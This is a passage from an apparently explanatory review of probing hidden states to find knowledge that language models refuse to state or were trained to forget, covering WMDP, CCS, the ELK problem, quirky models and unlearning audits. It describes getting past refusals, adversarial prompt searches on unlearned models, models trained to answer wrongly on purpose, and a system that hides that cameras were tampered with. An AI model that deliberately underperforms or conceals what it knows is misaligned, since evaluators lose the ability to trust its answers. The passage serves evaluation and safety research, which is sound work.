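| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The probe gained almost nothing on the three science benchmarks, which are the closest to WMDP. MMLU STEM includes college biology, college chemistry and computer security. The probe had about 10,000 labelled training examples for it, while Qwen had none, so the comparison favoured the probe. The test was also big enough to reveal a large gap. If each question appeared in eight orders, the 10,120 test items came from 1,265 questions. Because the probe and Qwen chose the same option 89.7 percent of the time, the 95 percent interval for the gain would extend at most 1.8 points either way.

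The gap on WMDP should therefore be small for an ordinary model that answers the questions willingly. A large gap after unlearning would be more informative, because it probably would not have existed before. However, this expectation is based on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and on widely taught subjects. Ye and colleagues found a 22-point gap on four-option questions about facts that had appeared only once in a model's training data, and some hazardous material is similarly rare.

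The large gaps elsewhere may not be gaps in knowledge. The knowledge probe got 80.1 percent on TruthfulQA with Qwen's hidden states. TurnTrout (2025) reports in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The correct answers have a recognisable style. According to *judging by the cover*, 25 percent of them begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Park and colleagues sampled four options for each question, so the two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. But a probe trained on labelled answers could learn the same cues, and only a text baseline on the same options would show how much they contributed.

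TruthfulQA's creators have since introduced a two-option version. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, they chose wrong answers similar in format and length to the correct ones where possible. Repeating the probing experiment on this version would be a simple test of whether the 21-point gap remains.

On BBQ, the problem looks more like a misplaced threshold. "Undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions, but Llama chose it only 13 to 27 percent of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. Adding a constant to Llama's score for that option might close much of the gap. Park and colleagues compared the probe with the model's uncorrected choices, so their results can't distinguish this kind of miscalibration from concealed knowledge.

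### Changing the answer with KAPPA

Park and colleagues also tried to make models act on what the knowledge probe found. They trained a *prediction probe* on the same hidden states to predict which option the model would choose, right or wrong. Their method, KAPPA, then changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match those of the knowledge probe:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_know − s_pred)

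Here h is the original hidden state, and s_know and s_pred list the two probes' scores for the options. Each column of W contains the prediction probe's weights for one option. Suppose the prediction probe scores option A at 3 and option C at 1, while the knowledge probe scores them at 1 and 4. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state that lowers A's prediction score by 2 and raises C's by 3. In the experiments, the researchers first multiplied the knowledge scores by 10 or 30, so the changes were much larger than in this example.

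On TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent when applied at six layers, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3 percent. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 58.8 to 64.1 percent. On MMLU STEM, KAPPA changed neither model's accuracy by more than about half a point.

This shows that changing these directions changes the answer, which a probe alone can't establish. It doesn't show that the model knew the correct answers, because KAPPA passes on whatever the knowledge probe learned from its labels. If the probe had learned to give higher scores to options that begin with "No", KAPPA would push the model toward them too. Some results suggest a broader effect. Using the TruthfulQA probes on BBQ-Age increased the agreement between the model and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points. KAPPA also raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7 to 44.2 percent when Qwen wrote its own answers.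 But both benchmarks often reward cautious answers, so the probes may have learned to identify cautious answers rather than correct ones.

Ordinary elicitation made a much larger difference in mathematics. Qwen got 47.8 percent of the GSM8K problems right when it had to choose an option immediately, and its probe got 50.3 percent. Qwen got 91.6 percent when it could write a free-form answer. An evaluator who relied only on the probe would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

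The gap on TruthfulQA also shrank with model size, from 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B to 14.2 for Qwen3-14B and 9.6 for Qwen3-32B. The logic experiments showed the same trend. Neither study tested frontier models, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### Does this explain the gap in *Inside-Out*?

Villuri and colleagues write that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. In *Inside-Out*, by contrast, the probe beat the output scores by 40 percent on average. The two results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions about different tasks, and a misplaced threshold can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap.

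*Inside-Out* already included an output margin among its baselines. Its true-or-false judgement is the probability the model assigns to "correct" rather than "incorrect", and a probability p corresponds to a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)). The probability of 0.980 for "Volvo Buses" gives a margin of 3.9, and the probability of 0.941 for "BMW" gives 2.8. Subtracting 3 from the margins of all six candidates would make the model reject most of them, but K would still be 5/8 because their order would not change.

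Ties, like the one between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", are a minor exception because they lower K. If an offset pushes many probabilities close to 1, rounding may make different scores equal. Ranking by margins at full precision reduces this risk.

A more plausible explanation is that only the probe had labelled answers to learn from. It could have learned how to weigh different signals, or what correct answers tend to look like. In Gekhman and colleagues' training data, every correct answer exactly matched the reference answer in Wikidata, while the wrong ones came from sampling with a lot of extra randomness. The reference answers they later added to the test candidates also came from Wikidata. A probe that had learned to favour clean, standard names would rank these answers higher. This could account for some of the answers that the model never wrote but the probe ranked first, though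 probably not all, because many wrong candidates are clean, standard names too.

The output baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. The true-or-false prompt asked for the letter "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it was not. The logic experiments showed that a model can make the right judgement and still have trouble linking it to a letter. The true-or-false score was the best of the three output scores, so the model can't have reversed the letters throughout, but asking for words instead of letters might have improved it.

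Two other studies show how much the choice of baseline can matter. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which groups of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than a weighted word count's, but only 0.033 higher than that of a baseline fitted to the uncertainty in the model's output. With 135 groups of questions, the 95 percent interval for the smaller difference is −0.074 to 0.141, so the study can't rule out a real advantage. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether models would answer correctly. Hidden states improved accuracy by 2.4 points over the best baseline using features of the prompt, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both studies predict how a model will perform on a question, so neither tests whether a probe can rank the answers to it.

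### The experiment that would decide

The fairest test would give the output scores the same labelled questions as the probe. Fitting a threshold would not help, because K ignores thresholds, but fitting a combination of several scores might. The Volvo question shows how. Take the margin from the true-or-false judgement and subtract half the logarithm of the length-normalised probability, which penalises answers that the model writes readily:

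| Candidate | Correct? | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 7.3 |
| BMW Group | no | 5.0 |
| Volvo | yes | 3.6 |
| BMW | no | 2.8 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.5 |
| Stellantis | no | below 0 |

K rises from 5/8 to 7/8 without access to hidden states. The weight of one half works on a question whose answer is already known, so it may fail on others. The experiment would fit the weights on the 2,000 training questions and test them on the 1,700 test questions. The combined score would still count as external because it uses only output probabilities.

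The researchers would compare four methods on identical candidates:

- the best single output score, with words instead of letters and several phrasings of each question
- a combination of output scores, fitted on the labelled questions
- a text classifier trained on the same labelled pairs, without access to the model
- the probe

Suppose the best single score has a K of 0.50 and the probe has 0.70. If the fitted combination reached 0.68, nearly all of the apparent hidden knowledge would be available from the output. If it reached only 0.52 and the text classifier did no better, the hidden states would contain information about the answers that these output scores lack. A high score for the text classifier would instead suggest that the wording of the candidate answers reveals which ones are correct.

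Training on three of the four relations and testing on the fourth would make the result more convincing. The same comparison would work on WMDP, where the researchers could hold out one topic at a time.

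## Probing when the correct answers are unavailable or too dangerous to use

Fitting a combination of output scores requires labelled answers, as does every probe described so far. WMDP's labels are public, but nobody publishes the answers to the questions that worry evaluators most, because those answers would also help attackers.

### Who can hold the answers

The likely holders of such questions are the specialists who write them, and the AI companies and government bodies that run private evaluations. Li and colleagues discuss *structured access*, in which ordinary users get a model after unlearning, while users such as virologists and security professionals get the original once the provider has checked who they are and what they intend to do. A holder could share questions on similar terms, although export controls may limit who can receive them.

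Probing produces saved hidden states and trained probes, which also need protection. Someone might be able to reconstruct the questions from the hidden states, so sharing those instead of the text isn't necessarily safe. A probe trained on dangerous answers could help a user choose among answers that an open model proposes, though this help may be small, as it was in *Inside-Out*.

Restricted labels make results hard to replicate. If an institute reports that its probe scored 60 percent on 200 secret questions, outsiders can't check the labels, fit a text baseline or look for near-duplicates of the questions in the training set. The institute can run these checks itself and publish the totals, and a second approved group can repeat them. Alternatively, outsiders could train a probe on public questions and send it to the institute, which would run it on the secret ones and return only the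 scores. Anyone could then reproduce everything except the run on the secret questions.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because they contained sensitive information, and used them as a private test. They compared two models' accuracy on the private and public questions before and after unlearning. CUT, a variant of their unlearning method, reduced Yi-34B's accuracy on the public questions from 76.3 to 30.9 percent and brought Zephyr-7B's to a similar level. Both before and after unlearning, each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

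For models like these, an evaluator can reasonably use the public biology score as a rough estimate of the score on sensitive questions of the same kind. The estimate is rough because, with 122 questions and an accuracy of about 65 percent, the 95 percent interval extends 8.5 points either way.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its four points form two clusters, with both models scoring high before unlearning and low afterwards. Many other sets of virology questions would probably show the same pattern, since CUT also sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU's introductory virology questions. A harder test would use twenty models with a range of scores and check whether the public score predicts the private one better than general ability does.

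The result doesn't cover chemistry or cybersecurity, which had no private test. It also might not hold if a developer reduced a model's performance on only one of the two kinds of question. Filtering only the most sensitive documents out of the training data might lower the private score but not the public one, while training a model to fail the WMDP questions could do the reverse.

Finally, the comparison looked at the models' answers, so it doesn't show that a probe trained on the public questions would work on the private ones. Whoever holds the 122 questions could easily test this, and they would only have to release the scores.

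### Training on harmless questions

An evaluator who trains a probe on harmless subjects needs dangerous labels only for the final test. A high score on that test is fairly easy to interpret because the probe can't have learned any dangerous facts from its training labels, although cues in the wording could still raise the score. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the probe doesn't work outside the subjects it was trained on.

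Some probes transfer well from one kind of statement to another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on true and false arithmetic statements and tested them on factual ones. With no instructions in the prompt, a probe trained on one arithmetic set reached an average AUC of 0.96, while a probe trained on another transferred only weakly. When the prompt told the model to judge whether the statement was true, the averages rose to 1.0 and 0.96, respectively. But the probes failed on harder tasks, where the hidden states for true and false statements were difficult to separate at all.

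The choice of training subjects also matters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on any of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the others. But a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on those five types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Poor transfer between two subjects is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth differently in each. An evaluator should train on many harmless subjects instead of one.

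Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether probes trained on general knowledge work on specialised questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but contrasted these with specialised domains such as the biomedical questions in BioASQ. It concluded that different domains use unrelated directions in the hidden states. If so, a general-knowledge probe would probably not work well on virology. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, with Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUC on MMLU than probes trained on 70 percent of the MMLU questions themselves.

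The two studies used different kinds of probe, which may explain part of their disagreement. The first study's probes read the last layer at the end of the model's output and estimated whether that output was correct. They might have detected the model's confidence or its familiarity with the question instead. Middle layers also usually work better than the last one. The study trained its probes with a penalty that sets many of their weights to exactly zero. Two such probes can have unrelated weights even when the activations they read contain much the same information.

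An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by testing the probe on a harmless subject that is as specialised as the dangerous one, such as the biochemistry of yeast. If the probe works there but fails on the restricted questions, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the restricted knowledge. If the probe fails on both, the low score on the restricted questions is only weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

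### Models trained to make mistakes

The restricted questions are often harder than the harmless ones available for training, and the model may also answer them wrongly on purpose or out of habit. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested both difficulties together. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. This produced 96 "quirky" models that answered correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" did.

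In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. A probe that learned to predict the model's output would reproduce Bob's errors, while one that read the model's knowledge would still identify the correct sums.

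They measured success as a share of the gap between two reference probes:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe recovered 89 percent.

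Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answers, but probes on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95 percent of the best layer's. If the best AUC on Alice's easy questions is 0.90, for example, they would choose the first layer with an AUC of at least 0.88. This rule suits hazardous domains because it needs no labels from the final test.

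The results were worse on SciQ, a set of science questions and the closest of the 12 sets to WMDP. The probe with the best overall average recovered only 40 percent of the gap there. But the models had barely learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on SciQ, which would make the gap small and the percentage unreliable.

Quirky models are also easier to probe than most real models. Their training included correct answers to the same type of question, which probably made the correct answer prominent in the hidden states. A model that learned some virology from a few papers has not had that training.

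Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested transfer on a task closer to cybersecurity. They trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The AUC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The commands were in the prompt, so the task depended more on judging them than on recalling obscure facts.

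### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a probing method that needs no labelled answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The evaluator writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", for example "Is carbon dioxide the gas that forms when vinegar reacts with baking soda? Yes". The model's hidden states for the two versions differ because the final word is different and because one answer is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the evaluator subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from the hidden state of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions.

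A linear probe then turns each adjusted hidden state into a probability that the answer is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training searches for the weights that minimise the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Suppose that, for some choice of weights, the weighted sums for the vinegar pair are 5.2 for "Yes" and −2.4 for "No", and the averages over all questions are 3.0 and −1.0. Subtracting the averages leaves 2.2 and −1.4. With the probe's constant set to zero, the logistic function turns these into p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Other probabilities would give these losses:

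| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's answer comes from the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, which means "Yes". But the last row has a perfect loss and the wrong answer. The method can at best divide the answers into two groups, and we need another way to tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, although they also describe a way to choose without them.

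Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 62.8 percent for the models' own output scores and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Moving the threshold so that half of the models' answers fell on each side raised the accuracy of the output scores to 67.2 percent, closing about half of the gap with CCS.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. They saw similar behaviour when the example answers were correct, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model more than the false answers did. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model's knowledge survives attempts to mislead it.

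### Many features satisfy the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with more than ten words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss would be zero, yet the probe would only have sorted the questions by length. A second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss.

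The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS had classified the reviews well without the added words, but its accuracy fell to 50 percent with them. In many training runs, the probe instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

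A more natural distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a reviewer called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. A probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the hidden states contained the right information, but CCS found a different feature.

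CCS also agreed closely with a simpler method that doesn't use the logic of negation and just finds the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states vary most. Both methods therefore seem to find whatever feature is most prominent. In a hazardous domain, that feature might be how dangerous an answer sounds, and an evaluator without labels would have trouble noticing.

On quirky models, CCS recovered 54 percent of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when they used all the questions. Label-free methods are attractive mainly because they can train directly on questions nobody can label, but here doing so made CCS worse. With Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts reduced the share CCS recovered from 67 percent to about zero, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87 to 83. This is a practical concern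 because WMDP questions also vary in wording.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Labels record what people believe, so they solve only part of the problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, so the predicted pictures would look good whatever was happening. The system may have worked out that the cameras would be wrong, and the difficulty is getting it to report this.

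The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compare two worlds in which a camera shows a diamond. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Researchers might train one system to answer questions about the diamond using another system's internal state. The trained system could become a *direct translator*, which reports what the other system knows, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person viewing the camera image would believe. The human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds because the images are identical. If people label only the cases they understand, both kinds of system can fit the training data perfectly.

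A knowledge probe can go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator trains one on school chemistry, where common belief and the truth nearly always coincide, the probe might learn to detect what most people would say. The evaluator could test for this by asking which gas makes up most of the air we breathe out. Many people would say carbon dioxide, but the answer is nitrogen. If the probe ranks the popular wrong answer first on many questions like this, it may be detecting common belief, or the model itself may share the misconceptions. The second explanation is unlikely if the model answers these questions correctly when asked directly.

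Farquhar and colleagues expect future label-free methods to face this difficulty even if they use more logical rules than CCS does. Language models learn to predict text by people with many different opinions, so they probably represent what various groups believe, and a group's false beliefs can be as logically consistent as true ones.

### Later attempts at a solution

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for CCS that groups similar hidden states and subtracts each group's average. This should remove distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed" before training begins. Canavan and colleagues tried the method in some of their experiments and didn't think the results changed their conclusions.

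*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model's predictions rather than its hidden states. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, this worked as well as training on the correct labels, and the researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. These results show that label-free methods can be useful, but they are weaker evidence that such methods find truth, because labels based on the recognisable style of TruthfulQA's correct answers could also be predictable from one another.

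Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods and probes trained on easy questions under less favourable conditions, and none was reliable. Adding a character's opinion to mathematics problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. When the prompt asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than whether it was true.

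Another test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. The methods gave about equally confident scores to both, even when they ranked the mathematical solutions well. If the same happened in a hazardous domain, a probe could give confident scores on questions the model knows nothing about. Combining several probes, or adding labelled easy questions to CCS, helped in only some tests.

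Canavan and colleagues warn that without labels, such failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. The failures are easier to detect in hazardous domains than in the case Christiano and colleagues describe, because specialists know the answers. Someone with as few as 122 restricted questions can check whether a probe trained on other data is badly wrong, provided the model can answer some of them.

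## Testing models that refuse or have been trained to forget

Specialists who have labelled questions can test the two kinds of model that make probing attractive: models that refuse to answer hazardous questions and models whose developers have tried to remove the knowledge. Refusal rarely interferes with multiple-choice tests, because the usual scoring compares only the model's scores for the four answer letters. A probe is more useful when a question has no answer options, or when refusal training has also distorted the letter scores.

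### Refused answers in the hidden states

Shrivastava and Holtzman asked three small open chat models for numbers that such models often decline to give, such as the average IQ of a country's population or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 6-billion-parameter Yi-6B-Chat. The questions covered countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. The researchers used prompts that got past the refusals, recorded the number each model gave, and dropped cases where it still gave none.

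The researchers took the hidden states from a different, harmless prompt. For each entity, they ran the model on the sentence "This document describes [entity]", which contains no request, and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then used ridge regression on these hidden states to predict the number that the model had given for that entity. For nurses, the probe would use the hidden state at the end of this sentence to predict the substance abuse rate that the model had output in response to the other prompt.

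They scored the probes by *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 if the predictions plotted against the answers form a rising straight line and 0 if the two have no linear relation. For the larger Gemma model, most correlations at the best layer were around 0.7, and some exceeded 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the answers. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations reached about 0.6. Probes worked much better on countries and occupations than on political figures and invented names.

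The prompts may have created some of the answers they obtained. The researchers used two kinds of prompt, and the probes generally predicted the answers to one kind better. Reading the hidden states from those prompts instead of the neutral sentence usually raised the correlation, in one case by about 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that a model may make up a number to suit the prompt, in which case it had no stored answer when it refused.

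The researchers also tested whether the information was already in the models before refusal training. Base models haven't learned to refuse, so they asked the base version of each model the same questions directly and trained probes on its hidden states and answers. They then applied these probes to the chat version's hidden states without retraining them. On many questions, especially those about countries, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model itself. On political figures and invented names, it often did much worse. Refusal training therefore seems to leave some of these representations roughly unchanged.

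In a third experiment, the researchers asked the chat models to compare entities, for example to say which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity and turned the choices into one score per entity with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two entities' scores. A lead of 1.1 corresponds to winning about 75 percent of comparisons. For two of the questions about occupations (average IQ and the percentage of women), the larger Gemma's scores ranked the occupations much as the probe did, with a rank correlation above 0.7.

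Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information their probes decode. The agreement between that information and the models' choices suggests this, but the researchers didn't change the hidden states to see whether the choices changed. They also had to get past refusals to obtain the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show that the information affects ordinary conversations.

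### What this says about technical knowledge

These results concern social stereotypes, many of which have no true value. The labels were the model's own answers, so a correlation of 0.9 measures how well the probe predicts those answers, not whether they are right. A text encoder trained on the same labels might also do well, because it would have learned many of the same stereotypes from ordinary text. The main experiments don't include that comparison.

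The neutral sentence is also better suited to testing for stereotypes than for chemistry knowledge. Many texts associate nursing with women, so the association may appear in the hidden states as soon as the model processes the word "nurse". The answer to the vinegar question depends on how two ingredients react, and a model may not compute it until a prompt mentions both. If a probe found nothing after "This document describes vinegar", that would be weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the reaction.

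A more direct test would take technical questions that a chat model refuses, label them with experts' answers, and compare the chat model with its base version. The evaluator would train a probe on each model using harmless questions, check that the two probes did equally well on such questions, and then test both on the refused ones. If both probes ranked the correct option first on 60 percent of the refused questions, the refusal training would have left the information in place. If the base model's probe scored 60 percent and the chat model's scored 35 percent, the chat model might be refusing without working out the answer.

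### How representation misdirection changes hidden states

Refusal training aims to change what a model says, whereas unlearning aims to change what it knows. The method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP is called *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), and it works directly on the hidden states that a probe reads. Training minimises the sum of two losses at one chosen layer:

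forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over tokens of ordinary text

total = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h_new is the hidden state of the model being trained, h_old is the original model's hidden state for the same token, and u is a fixed random vector of length 1. The number c sets the target size of the hidden states on hazardous text, and α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. For biology, the hazardous text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

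With Zephyr-7B, the researchers calculated the losses at layer 7 and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32.

This can disable later layers without changing them. Suppose, for example, that hidden states have only two numbers, and two questions produce (3, 1) and (1, 3). Transformer layers normally rescale a hidden state to a standard size before using it. After rescaling, the first number is 1.34 for one question and 0.45 for the other, a difference of 0.89. Now suppose training adds 300 to every number, which gives (303, 301) and (301, 303). After rescaling, the first numbers are 1.003 and 0.997, a difference of less than 0.01. Later layers receive almost the same input for both questions, so they can hardly produce different answers.

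A linear probe could still tell these two hidden states apart, because it could subtract the 300. But the forget loss also penalises the remaining differences between them. The loss reaches zero only when every token of hazardous text has the same hidden state, c·u, and then no probe at that layer could beat guessing. RMU therefore trains for low probe accuracy, which would occur whether or not the weights still contained the facts.

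The 25 layers after layer 7 are identical in the original and unlearned Zephyr models, so whatever they stored is still there. Only knowledge stored in layers 5 to 7 could have been lost. If an evaluator ran a question through the original model, copied all its hidden states at layer 7 into the unlearned model, and let the later layers continue, the output would be identical to the original model's.

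### What the early probes found

Li and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy was close to guessing at every layer, and took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. Because RMU works by disrupting one layer, the result shows that the disruption carries through to the later layers, but it can't show that the facts are gone.

Zephyr's scores on related subjects also look more like disruption than deletion:

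| Zephyr-7B's accuracy | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 |

Li and colleagues wanted unlearning to preserve knowledge of introductory virology, but accuracy on it fell to the level of guessing. The model probably learned to disrupt its processing of any text that resembles the hazardous papers, regardless of which facts a question asks about. They also used an automated search for adversarial prompts to try to extract two hazardous answers from an unlearned Yi-34B, but the search failed and the model produced gibberish. A model that had never been trained on the subject would more probably have written fluent wrong answers.

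Probes gave the opposite result on a model trained to forget by a different method. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the Harry Potter books, using text in which generic terms replaced the books' own names and vocabulary. After this training, the model continued passages with details specific to the books 77 percent less often. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) then tested the model in several other ways, including with linear probes and contrast-consistent search, the label-free method.

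The test used 1,239 trivia questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. In the easy version, where the wrong answers were less plausible, supervised probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. In the hard version, they were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model. Supervised probes on either model were more accurate than the original model's own answers in both versions. The label-free probes were less stable from layer to layer, and on hard questions they barely matched the accuracy of the models' own answers.

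Lynch and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model represents the knowledge about as well as the original. This is probably right, but equal probe scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the wrong answers, and without a text-only baseline it is unclear how much GPT-4's writing style helped the probes on both models.

The unlearned model's answers are stronger evidence. When Lynch and colleagues asked for short written answers to the trivia questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original. The training had made it avoid the books' vocabulary when continuing a story, but it could still answer questions about the books. In this case, an evaluator could have found the remaining knowledge by asking in another format, without access to hidden states.

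### A recent audit of forgotten texts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. They used two public datasets, TOFU (profiles of 200 invented authors) and MUSE (BBC News articles and Harry Potter material). Their linear probes predicted whether a text belonged to the *forget set*, the material the model was supposed to forget. The probes could still do this after unlearning with all the main methods tested, even where the usual output measures indicated success.

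Goel and colleagues then asked how much of this information the original and unlearned models share. Let Y record whether a text is in the forget set, B be the original model's hidden state, and U be the unlearned model's. They divide the information about Y as follows:

I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

*Unlearned knowledge* is the information found only in the original model, and *residual knowledge* is the information both models share. Suppose the original model's hidden states carry 0.8 bits about membership, the unlearned model's carry 0.6 bits, and 0.5 bits are shared. Then 0.3 bits count as unlearned and 0.5 as residual. The remaining 0.1 bits are new in the unlearned model, perhaps because unlearning itself changed the hidden states for the texts it targeted.

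To estimate the shared information about Y, Goel and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on each model's final hidden layer and penalised the two probes for disagreeing. They measured how much uncertainty about Y both probes could remove while making matching predictions. This estimate is a lower bound, so they treat a high value as a definite warning that unlearning is incomplete.

That conclusion goes too far, because a model can distinguish text in the forget set from other text without knowing the facts in it. If a model must forget Harry Potter and keep the news, almost any language model's hidden states will distinguish the two subjects, even if that model was never trained on the books. Such a model would share a lot of information about forget-set membership with the original model, and so would score high on residual knowledge. RMU can make the signal even more obvious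 because it greatly enlarges the hidden states on forgotten material. A probe could then identify the forget set from their size alone without finding any of the answers.

A reference model trained without the forget set is still needed for comparison. TOFU makes such a model practical to train, because researchers add the invented profiles in a short round of extra training and can repeat that round with only the profiles to be kept. Only membership information beyond what the reference model contains would count as residual in the unlearned model.

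Goel and colleagues report that residual knowledge correlates strongly with how vulnerable a model is to known attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data. This is better evidence that their measure captures something important, at least for private or copyrighted text. Neither collection covers hazardous science, so an evaluator using WMDP would still have to probe for the answers themselves.

### Forgetting without changing the weights

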